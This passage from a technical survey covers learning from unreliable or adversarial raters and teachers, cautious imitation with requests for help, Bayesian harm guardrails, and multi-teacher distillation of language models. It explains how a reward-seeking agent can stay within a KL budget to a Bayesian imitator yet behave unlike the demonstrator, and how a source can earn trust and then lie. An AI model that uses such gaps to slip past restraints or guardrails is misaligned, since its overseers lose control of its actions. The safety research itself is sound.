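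σ((−α_k) · (−ΔR)) = σ(α_k · ΔR).

Reversing the reward changes the sign of every ΔR. If every trust value also changes sign, each product of trust and ΔR stays the same, and so does the probability of every label. The original and reversed values therefore fit any set of labels equally well, however large.

Suppose three raters prefer gentle wiping and a fourth prefers wiping that scratches the table. This could mean that gentle wiping is better and the fourth rater is an adversary, or that scratching is better and the first three are adversaries. The labels don't change the prior odds between these two explanations.

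A prior can strongly favour the majority. If each of four raters is reliable with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the prior probability that the three who agree are reliable and the fourth is opposed is proportional to 0.9³ × 0.1. The probability of the reverse is proportional to 0.1³ × 0.9, so the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the majority. But if the three who agree work for the same employer and are either all reliable or all opposed, the probabilities are proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, and the odds are even. Shared mistakes therefore weaken a majority just as they weaken the product of odds.

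Hosseini and colleagues proved that the labels determine the reward up to its overall sign and an added constant that does not affect preferences. The theorem assumes that the comparisons link all the records to one another and that the raters are linked through comparisons they share. It does not apply to their experiments, because every rater judged a separate set of pairs. In those experiments, the raters influence one another only because they all train the same reward network.

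### When following the majority works

The labels cannot determine the direction of the learned reward, so the training procedure has to. In what Hosseini and colleagues call the stabilised version, the reward starts at zero everywhere and all raters start with equal trust, so the first update is in effect a vote. If reliable raters outnumber adversaries (the reliable-majority condition), the reward begins to move in the right direction, and the trust updates then reinforce that movement.

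The method was tested on artificial data with a known true reward, and a run counted as correct if the learned and true rewards had a correlation above 0.5. The stabilised version was correct in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, but in none with one reliable rater and three adversaries. An agent that trains on a reversed reward does worse than one that ignores every rater, because it learns to do the opposite of the task.

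A separate set of runs varied the starting reward. Each column gives a typical size of the initial reward differences, and each entry is the percentage of runs that were correct.

| Raters | 0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 adversary | 100 | 98.5 | 34.5 | 16 |
| 2 reliable, 1 adversary, 1 random | 100 | 92 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100 | 100 | 13 | 0 |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversaries | 0.5 | 5 | 60.5 | 81.5 |

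Hosseini and colleagues attribute the failures in the last two columns to chance. A large random starting reward favours one direction before any rater has voted, and the raters who happen to agree with it gain trust. But chance alone would not favour the wrong direction so consistently. With three reliable raters and one random one, the largest starting reward never gave the correct direction.

Their formulas suggest another cause that they do not discuss. At the start, the largest α_k is 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies the trust gradient by 100. When the initial reward differences are around 1.4 and unrelated to the labels, every rater looks random and the gradient pushes every α_k down. With their learning rate, the first step is about 0.05, which takes α_k from 0.01 to about −0.04. All the raters then have negative trust, so training on a reliable majority reverses the learned reward.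 At a scale of 0.5, the first step is less than 0.01, so α_k stays positive. This calculation covers only the first step, but it fits the pattern in the table, including the success of large initial reward differences when most raters are adversaries.

Hosseini and colleagues tested all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial raters in a group of ten, running each 100 times to locate the threshold. The stabilised version was correct in about 99% of runs whenever reliable raters outnumbered adversaries. It was near chance when the two were equal in number and failed when there were more adversaries. Random raters mattered little, though many of them could make the result less clear when the numbers of reliable raters and adversaries were close. Reliable raters therefore need not be a majority of all raters, as long as they outnumber the adversaries.

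In these tests, every rater supplied the same number of labels. The first update adds up labels, so a single adversary who supplied more of them than all the reliable raters combined could probably outvote them. The same would apply to an adversary who registered under several names.

With three reliable raters, the stabilised version was still correct in every run when the fourth reversed its preferences only weakly or only some of the time. A weak but consistent adversary received a proportionally smaller negative trust. Trust in an adversary that reversed half of its answers at random was near zero, which is appropriate because such answers carry no information. Trust in one that reversed a quarter of them was slightly above zero.

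### Results on control tasks

Hosseini and colleagues then trained agents on four simulated control tasks. They added their method to PEBBLE, a preference-based method that treats all labels alike, and compared the combination with plain PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, which try to limit the effect of individual wrong labels. They also trained an agent on the true reward as an upper reference. The main comparisons used four simulated raters, one of them an adversary, and ten runs per method.

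In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm must sweep an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% with the true reward. PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero, and RIME succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL reached a return of about 800, compared with 570 for the best alternative. The differences were smaller when a random rater replaced the adversary.

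Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for a rater who is consistently wrong. A fairer comparison is with a version that learns each rater's probability of giving the correct label, much like Yamagata's consistency levels, because it can also reverse a rater's labels. They tested this version on a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and one adversary. Its score levelled off at about 850 and later fell to about 700, while TriTrust-PBRL reached about 950. Without the extra weighting by trust, TriTrust-PBRL reached only about 550 because the random raters kept too much influence.

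An adversary was often more useful than a random rater. On the walking task, adding an adversary to two reliable and two random raters gave a return of 533 after 500 comparisons, while adding a third random rater gave 263. The advantage appeared in three of the four matched pairs of mixtures and had mostly disappeared after 3,000 comparisons. These figures come from five runs per mixture. When adversaries dominated a mixture, more comparisons did not improve the return as they did in other mixtures.

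All the raters were simulated, and the adversaries followed a fixed rule. It is still unknown how often real raters are wrong so consistently that reversing their answers would help.

### What could replace the majority

Evidence from outside the feedback can show whether to trust or reverse a source, without relying on a majority. In the Pac-Man tests, the task reward provided this evidence even when there was only one trainer, with a consistency of 0.2. In preference learning, it may come from an occasional clear result, such as a finished task or a broken part.

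Another option is to use a few trusted labels. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied a manager who wants to find the best items in a large collection. Only a fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude. If α is below one half, the adversaries can imitate the reliable raters but with the items shuffled, so the manager cannot tell the groups apart from the ratings alone.

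Their method looks for groups of raters who agree. At most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the reliable one, so the manager rates a few items and keeps the group that fits these ratings best. The manager does this after everyone else has finished, so that the adversaries cannot adapt. To find the best fraction β of the items with an average loss of quality of about ε, the manager needs on the order of

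ln(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

ratings. This number does not grow with the number of raters or items. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, it is about 180 if the unstated constant is 1. The raters have to do far more. With as many raters as items, the bound for each of them is on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴), or 80,000 ratings in this example, though Steinhardt and colleagues write that this figure is probably not optimal. They also assume that reliable raters make independent errors, so a group that shares a mistake is still a problem.

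Choosing between a reward and its reverse should take much less evidence. The two rewards rank every pair in opposite orders, so each trusted comparison is evidence for one against the other. A few independent labels from a rater of known accuracy can be enough, as in the earlier example of a rater comparing two wiping motions. Knowing that one rater is reliable would also be enough in principle, because fixing the sign of one trust value fixes the signs of all the others. Hosseini and colleagues leave the use of such evidence to future work.

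### Sources that behave well first

An adversary could also give honest answers until the agent trusts it, then lie. Researchers have analysed this strategy for a forecaster who predicts yes-or-no outcomes using advice from two experts. The honest expert is right with probability μ, while the malicious one knows every outcome in advance. The forecaster uses Hedge weights with a fixed learning rate and sees the true outcome after each round.

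*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) proved that if an adversary must fix its whole plan in advance, lying every time does nearly as much damage over many rounds as the best plan, so the adversary gains almost nothing by behaving well first.

Suppose the honest expert is right 80% of the time and the adversary tells the truth for 100 rounds. The honest expert makes about 20 errors, so the forecaster follows the adversary and makes almost no errors. When the adversary starts to lie, its lead of 20 errors shrinks by about 0.8 per round, so the forecaster keeps following it for about 25 rounds and is wrong in nearly all of them. The forecaster therefore makes about 25 errors in 125 rounds, the same as if it had followed the honest expert throughout.

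The average is unchanged, but the errors now come in one long run. For a robot arm, 25 wrong movements in a row may be much worse than 25 scattered ones, so an adversary that behaves well first can still cause a failure on test 4.

An adversary that can react to its current weight gains more. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, analysed one that lies when its weight is at a chosen level ρ. If the honest expert contradicts the lie, the adversary's weight drops to a lower level, g(ρ). It then tells the truth until an error by the honest expert restores its weight. The forecaster's average loss per round is

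1 − μ + μ(1 − μ) · (ρ − g(ρ)).

With μ = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, g(ρ) is 0.27 and the loss is 0.237, compared with 0.2 for the honest expert alone. Bayraktar and colleagues proved that no adversary can raise the loss above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 here. The regret bound for Hedge given earlier sets a tighter upper limit of 0.325 at this learning rate. In simulations by Etesami and colleagues, an adversary that reacts did more total damage than one with a fixed plan, and the gap grew with the number of rounds.

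A learning rate that shrinks over time removes this advantage. With a rate of √(8 ln 2 / t) in round *t*, Bayraktar and colleagues proved that the average loss returns to 1 − μ in the long run, whatever the adversary does. But the weights then react slowly to real changes. After 10,000 rounds the rate is about 0.024, so an expert that has become outdated must make about 30 more errors than the other before its odds halve.

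These results depend on the agent seeing the true outcome in every round, but an agent that learns only from preferences does not see it. Hosseini and colleagues also did not test raters who change over time. In their model, trust in a rater stays positive as long as the answers that agree with the learned reward outweigh those that disagree. If the agent keeps all its labels and the reward differences are similar, a rater with 1,000 honest labels could add almost 1,000 reversed ones before losing all trust. A single trust value per rater would also barely change if a rater answered honestly except on the few comparisons that matter most, such as those in which the arm presses hard enough to crack the table.

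Even raters who aren't hostile may misreport their opinions to pull the result toward their own view. Suppose an agent averages three scores, and the raters' honest opinions are 4, 4 and 6. The third rater can move the average from 4.7 to 6 by reporting 10. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies such raters in the training of language models. It shows that regret grows in proportion to time under plain averaging. It proposes adjusting the raters' weights over time so that answering truthfully is in each rater's interest, which limits regret to roughly the square root of time. Apart from the proof, the evidence comes from simulations.

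This approach relies on raters caring about their future influence. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers the case where the agent learns from a fixed set of labels collected beforehand. There are no later rounds in this case, so a designer cannot discourage misreporting by lowering a rater's weight in them.

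## Imitating a mixture of demonstrators and asking for help when they disagree

An agent that learns only from ratings has to act while it is still unsure which raters to trust. If a demonstrator is available, the agent can imitate them and hand over control when it is unsure what they would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Its guarantee is directly relevant to test 4 because it limits how likely the agent is to cause events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had been in control throughout.

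This imitator has one continuous run, with no separate training phase in which it can make mistakes without lasting consequences. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the task restarts, as if a driving agent got a new car after every crash.

### How the imitator decides when to ask

The agent starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. A model gives a probability for every action, and these probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the agent updates the weights as in Bayesian model averaging, but it does not average the models when it acts. At each step, it does the following:

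1. It ranks the models by weight.
2. It keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. These are the leading models.
3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives to that action.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

For example, with weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the third model needs a weight of about 0.0495 and stays, while the fourth needs 0.05 and drops out.

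Suppose the wiping arm can press softly or hard, and there are two leading models.

| Probabilities of soft and hard pressing | Lowest for soft | Lowest for hard | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The agent's models are guesses about whoever answers its questions, and their weights don't measure whose advice is good. If three operators take turns at random, the agent learns to imitate the whole group, including any careless operator in it. The agent's list of models must then include a model of this mixture, because no model of a single operator describes the answers.

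### What the theorems guarantee

Write θ for the probability of asking at a given step, |A| for the number of actions and w\* for the prior weight of the model that describes the demonstrator correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| · (24/w\* + 12) / α³

and the sum runs over all steps, however many there are. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking shrinks toward zero, though the agent may never stop asking completely.

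The correct model stays among the leading models for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w\*. With w\* = 0.1 and α = 0.001, this is 99%. While it stays there, the lowest probability for an action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own probability. When the agent asks, the demonstrator's policy chooses. Adding the two gives

P(agent's run takes *a*) ≤ (1 + θ) · P(demonstrator takes *a*).

In the first row of the table, if the model (0.6, 0.4) is correct, the arm presses softly with probability 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.66, which is 1.1 times the demonstrator's probability. If the demonstrator would never take a particular action, the right-hand side is zero, so the agent never takes it either.

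For events that are merely unlikely under the demonstrator, the guarantee is much weaker, because the factors 1 + θ multiply over time. Let *p* be the probability that an event happens within *t* steps when the demonstrator is in control. The probability that it happens in the agent's run, with the correct model still among the leading ones, is at most about

t² · s / [ln(t² · s / (27p))]³,

leaving out a smaller correction. This falls as *p* falls, but only as fast as a power of a logarithm.

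With two actions, w\* = 0.1 and α = 0.001, *s* is about 5 × 10¹¹. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on the event is then below 1 only if *p* is below about 10^−345,000. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound here. Since θ is at most 1, each step at most doubles the probability, so the event becomes at most 2^1,000, or about 10^301, times as likely. That bound is still too loose to be useful for a one-in-a-billion event. The bound on asking is just as loose. Cohen and colleagues call its dependence on α unfortunate and do not know whether anyone can improve it.

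In their one simulation, the imitator did far better than these bounds. A demonstrator at a travel agency chose restaurant features for three clients, and a client would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 models with α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 times a client needed a recommendation, and no client quit. If all the models had equal priors, the limit *s* for this task would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

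### What the guarantees assume

The theorems need more than a willing demonstrator:

- One of the candidate models describes the demonstrator exactly. This is realizability, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is infeasible in many settings.
- The designer sets α well below the prior weight of that model, preferably by a few orders of magnitude. The designer has to estimate this weight, and the paper offers no general way to do so.
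- The demonstrator can answer at any step. An arm that is already slipping may not be able to wait.
- The environment and the demonstrator react the same way to an action whoever chose it. The bound on unlikely events needs this condition.
- The number of actions is finite, the models form a list (which may be endless), and the agent can compute their weights.
- The demonstrator is safe. This is no condition of the proofs, but without it they promise little, because they only compare the agent with the demonstrator.

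The agent aims to match the demonstrator, so it fails test 1 unless the demonstrator is optimal.

### When all the leading models share an error

The third row of the table shows what can happen without realizability. Suppose the demonstrator always presses softly on glass, but both leading models reflect demonstrations on wooden tables and give hard pressing a probability of 0.9. Because the models agree, the agent presses hard on the glass nine times in ten and never asks for help. The agent updates the weights only when the demonstrator chooses an action, so further wiping cannot correct the error.

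Such agreement is more likely because a posterior tends to concentrate on the closest wrong model. Suppose a demonstrator presses hard half the time, and two models put the probability of hard pressing at 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest probabilities are 0.3 for hard and 0.4 for soft, so the agent at first asks for help with the remaining probability, 0.3. After 100 evenly split demonstrations, the odds in favour of the 0.6 model are 794 to 1, as in the coin example. With α = 0.01, the other model drops out. The agent then presses hard 60% of the time and never asks again, although its only remaining model is wrong. A smaller α would only delay this.

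A single decision can be safe under a weaker condition, which is that at least one leading model gives the dangerous action a probability no higher than the demonstrator's. The agent is then no more likely than the demonstrator to take that action, not counting cases where it hands over control. A varied set of imperfect models might therefore protect the agent well, but no theorem here shows that the right imperfect model will be among the leading ones when the agent needs it. Cohen and colleagues leave approximate realizability to others, though they find it plausible that if the best approximation in the imitator's set gives bad events a low probability, the imitator would too.

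### Pessimism with a mentor

An agent that pursues a reward may be able to do better than its demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had earlier applied the same caution to models of the world. Their agent can ask a demonstrator, whom they call a mentor, to take over. The agent collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fraction β of the posterior. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

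To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if the modeled mentor would get a higher return in that world than the agent's worst-case return plus a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case return is zero.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns 1, choosing tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent comes to choose heads more than half the time.

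The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the arm cracking a table. Among the agent's models is a world identical to the real one until the first crack, after which the reward is zero forever. As long as no table cracks, both worlds predict the same data, so the evidence can never favour one over the other. If the pessimistic agent keeps the second world in its set, any plan that cracks a table has a worst-case value of zero from that point on. The agent then chooses something else or defers. With w_E for the prior weight of that second world, the probability that the agent never cracks the first table by its own action is at least

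1 − (1 − β) / w_E.

If w_E is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999.

The main advantage is that the designer doesn't have to define the harmful event. But the same reasoning applies to harmless novelties, so a very pessimistic agent may also leave the first round table to the mentor. The theorem also doesn't cover the second cracked table, because a cracked table is no longer unprecedented. It assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the models. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that can be computed in practice only for very simple sets of models, and they support it with proofs.

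### Why staying close to a Bayesian imitator may not limit an agent

A simpler way to restrain a reward-seeking agent is to train an imitator and then require the agent to stay close to it. Language model developers have commonly done this by penalizing the KL divergence D(agent‖imitator). In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this gives little protection when the imitator is a Bayesian average.

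Suppose the demonstrator never presses hard on glass. The imitator has seen no glass, so it gives hard pressing a 1% chance. This is a good prediction, since D(demonstrator‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that is certain to press hard diverges from the imitator by ln 100, or 4.6 nats, at that step, which is within a total budget of 10 nats. But its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. The demonstrator and the agent can therefore both have a small divergence from the imitator without being close to each other.

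The agent may also be penalized only once for switching to a simple pattern. A good predictor soon assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing, so each further step adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The paper's theorem makes this precise for an idealized imitator that considers every computable policy and halves the prior weight for each extra bit of program length. For every model of the demonstrator, a slightly longer program behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues the reward. If the addition takes 20 bits, these programs hold at least about a millionth of the total weight. No demonstration before the event can count against them. An agent that behaves as they predict therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats (20 · ln 2) over its whole run. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which Cohen and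 colleagues prove happens extremely slowly.

Models of the same kind, which match the truth until something new happens, protected the 2020 agent. That agent was pessimistic and considered the worst that such a model predicted, so the model made it cautious. But if a reward-seeking agent only has to stay close to an average of models, the small probability that such a model adds to an action can be enough to allow that action.

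Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model weak by 2026 standards. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). With 20 nats, agents learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to stay silent too, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 85% with the 10-nat agents.

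The experiment covered six agents, after the team discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Cohen and colleagues concede that it doesn't test the theorem directly, since the systems were too weak. It does support one step of the argument, that a limited budget can allow a lasting switch to simple behaviour that a human teacher would hardly ever show.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring how close a policy stays to the 2021 imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns it. If the correct model is among them, these probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so any policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. When no policy can stay within the limit, the agent has to ask for help. Nobody knew how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a language model. Cohen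 and colleagues were reluctant to endorse using a group of trained networks instead where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.

### Bounding harm by the most cautious plausible theory

The same caution can be used to check any agent's proposed actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that estimates the probability of harm from each action and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit.

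Suppose one theory of the world has a weight of 0.9 and predicts a 1% chance that pressing hard breaks the table, and another has a weight of 0.1 and predicts a 50% chance. The weighted average is 5.9%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit allows the action if it uses the average but blocks it if it uses the highest estimate among the leading theories.

Bengio and colleagues define the leading theories with the same α rule as the 2021 imitator. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the leading theories' highest estimate of harm probability is at least the true value at every step and for every action. They prove a second bound for independent draws from a fixed distribution, using the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. This bound holds only after a sufficient number of observations, which they do not specify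 in the theorem.

They tested both guardrails in 10,000 simulated episodes. The agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the episode. When α was near zero, the guardrail that uses α blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the guardrail that averages.

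With 1,024 possible reward rules and equal priors, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is near the end of the range where the agent could do very little. The risk limit for each action also has to be much lower than the overall risk a designer would accept. If each action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions would be 93%.

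The true rule was always among the 1,024, so the experiment didn't test what happens when all the theories are wrong. If every leading theory misses a danger, the highest estimate misses it too. Bengio and colleagues list other open problems, including how to limit overcaution and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in a learned risk estimate.

Approximation brings an error of its own, even with a good set of theories. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines this for Golden Handcuffs, a method that Ebtekar and Cohen proposed the same year. That agent considers it possible that rewards could fall as low as −L, although the usual maximum is 1, and a mentor takes over when the best return it expects is below a threshold. A learned predictor makes the same decision as the exact Bayesian one if the exact value is further from the threshold than

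(L + 1) · b + ζ.

Here *b* limits how far the learned predictor's probabilities for whole sequences of events can be from the exact ones, and ζ limits the planning error. With L = 9, b = 0.02 and ζ = 0.05, the required margin is 0.25. Imagining worse outcomes makes the agent more cautious but also requires a more accurate predictor. The result compares the learned predictor with the ideal Bayesian one, and both can be wrong about the world.

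### Why regret bounds do not cover irreversible harm

The regret bounds in earlier sections don't need realizability, but they don't protect an agent from mistakes it can't undo. If each unit of loss is a broken arm, the earlier Hedge bound for 10 experts and 10,000 rounds allows the agent to break about 107 more arms than the best expert, or roughly one every 100 rounds. If the agent can't recover from the first break, a 1% risk in every round gives it a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of surviving all 10,000.

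Many regret bounds also compare the agent with the best policy on the same sequence of situations. After the arm breaks, even the best policy can achieve nothing, so the agent adds no further regret. Other theorems, like the one for RLPA, assume that the agent can recover or start again. Most of these algorithms learn by trying everything, which is the wrong approach when a single trial can do irreversible damage.

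Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure regret differently in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They require regret to go to zero as the number of rounds *T* grows, while the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help also goes to zero.

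They first prove that this is impossible in general. For example, a range of table surfaces could be divided into many sections, each with only one safe way to press, soft or hard, and learning which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero has to guess in most sections. In the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

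Two further assumptions make the goal achievable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The basic algorithm, for two actions, then works as follows in each round:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random according to Hedge weights, which reflect how often each policy has matched the mentor's answers.
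3. It looks for a recorded situation similar to the present one in which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If there is none, it asks.
4. If there is one, it takes the action.

This agent asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, even if its policies agree. It would ask about the glass table even if every policy proposed pressing hard, provided that its measure of similarity distinguishes glass from wood. It also asks occasional questions at random, which gives it another chance to discover an error its policies share. The agent still needs a realizability assumption, but in a different form: the policy class must contain the mentor's policy. The mentor must also be safe, because an agent that matches a mentor who eventually causes a catastrophe has zero regret.

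If each situation is described by *n* numbers, the regret over T rounds is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds with n = 1, these bounds are 0.01 and 100,000. With n = 10, they are 0.52 and about 720,000, so the agent might ask in most rounds and still be much less safe than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues support the algorithm with proofs and leave open the case where actions change later situations.

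In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for tasks with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. The algorithm relies on a mentor and on transferring knowledge between similar states. Both its regret and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than time. They write that this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in such an environment without resets.

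*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. An agent that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret. When situations are drawn independently from one distribution, a cautious algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than time. No algorithm can achieve this if every situation is far from anything familiar, because the agent then has no safe place to start learning. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation, so it is most informative when there are few.

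## Language models trained with several teachers or reward models

The imitators in the last section need a demonstrator who can answer at any step, and few people can do this. Another language model can, and developers now use such teachers to train language models token by token. The teachers are imperfect, so the developer has to decide which to follow and how closely.

### How on-policy distillation works

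A language model writes one token at a time. In the terms used so far, the state is the prompt plus the text written up to that point, and the action is the next token. In on-policy distillation, the model in training, called the student, writes an answer. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads the answer and supplies the probability with which it would have chosen each of the student's tokens. The student's reward for a token is

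ln(P_teacher(token) / P_student(token)).

If the student gives a token probability 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is 0.69. If the student gives it 0.2 and the teacher 0.02, the reward is −2.3. The average of this reward over the tokens the student samples is minus the KL divergence D(student‖teacher), so a student that maximizes it copies the teacher.

The method has two advantages over training on texts the teacher wrote. The student gets a separate reward for every token, and it gets these rewards in the states it reaches itself. The experiments with MAPS and RPI showed how much the second advantage matters, since records of a good expert seldom contain the situations a beginner gets into. But the teacher has to judge continuations of text it would not have written, and it may be less reliable there than on its own answers.

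### One teacher for each domain

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi used several teachers at once to train its model MiMo-V2-Flash. The company first trained a general model on example answers, then used reinforcement learning to train specialized teachers for tasks such as coding, web search, mathematics and safety. Finally, the student model wrote answers to prompts from all these domains, and the teacher for each prompt's domain scored them.

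This is fixed routing, in which the prompt's label determines which teacher gets a weight of 1, and the others get 0. The student doesn't learn the weights. By default, Xiaomi adds a second term to the reward, a constant α times a score for the finished answer, such as whether a program passes its tests. This term can train the student to depart from a teacher that is wrong, if the score is accurate and α is large enough.

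Xiaomi compared the student with the best teacher on 12 benchmarks. The student did better on eight and worse on four. The table includes one benchmark where the student did better and three where it did worse.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
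| Searching the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains is therefore too strong. On web search, the student closed less than a third of the gap between its original score and the teacher's. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student's own earlier version, so the training made the student worse. Xiaomi's account of the method includes no test with a faulty teacher.

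Other developers have adopted the approach. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, and the developers of Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 also merged specialists into one model. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering tasks, learned from four teachers, and each answer went only to the teacher assigned to its category.

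Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 also had a frozen copy of the student among its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that the copy keeps the student from drifting on prompts where the other teachers would push it toward unfamiliar behavior. RPI includes the learner among its experts for a similar reason, but it estimates when the learner is the better choice.

### How often the assigned teacher is right

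Routing by domain assumes that each subject's teacher is the right one for every question in that subject. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, physics and materials science, with one teacher for each subject. The assigned teacher answered 52.9% of the training questions correctly. At least one of the three teachers was right on 65.7%, so on about one question in eight the assigned teacher was wrong while another was right.

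He and colleagues therefore ignore the label. Each teacher first answers every question privately, and a program compares the answers with the known solution. When the student gets a question wrong, only teachers that answered it correctly may comment on the student's attempt. If another of the student's attempts was correct, it serves as a further guide. A slowly updated copy of the student uses this material to score the student's tokens.

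This raised the average accuracy of one student, Qwen3-8B, by 4.64 points and its accuracy in the weakest subject by 14.79 points, though the test set had only 79 questions per subject. The two smaller Qwen3 students' accuracy became more even across subjects but did not improve on average. With Llama-3.1-8B, none of the methods that trained on the student's own answers helped.

A correct private answer also doesn't guarantee good advice. The teacher may have reached the answer by chance or may misidentify the student's mistake, and He and colleagues call their check an allocation rule rather than a proof of correctness. Two related methods test the advice more directly. In *Knowing When to Teach* (2026), a teacher's scores count only if the teacher can continue the student's unfinished answer to the correct result. In *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026), a teacher's influence depends on how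 much it demonstrably improves the answer on a specific criterion. All three methods need a reliable way to check answers, which developers have for mathematics but not for most advice.

### Weights without labels or checks

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distill What You Trust*, give every teacher a weight at every token, without using labels or known solutions. They do this because a prompt may ask for a derivation, a program that checks it and an answer in a set format, and no single specialist is best at all three.

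Their teachers all began as copies of one model before each received its own training. At each token, the method measures how far a teacher's preferences among possible next tokens have moved from those of the original model. It divides this distance by the teacher's average distance to get a score r_k, and sets

w_k = r_k^7 / Σ_j r_j^7.

If one teacher has a score of 1.3 and the other two have scores of 1, the first gets 76% of the weight. The weighting is based on the idea that specialist training changes a model most in its own specialty. This held on average for the three teachers, which specialized in mathematics, programming and following instructions.

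Sun and colleagues trained each student five times. On prompts with a single clear domain, the overall score rose from 24.89 to 30.18 with fixed routing, 30.04 with the computed weights and 27.95 with equal weights. The standard deviations across the five runs were between 0.25 and 0.59, so the difference between routing and computed weights is negligible, but both clearly beat equal weights. On prompts that mixed domains, where no single label applied, the computed weights scored 30.41 and the best alternative without labels scored 27.96.

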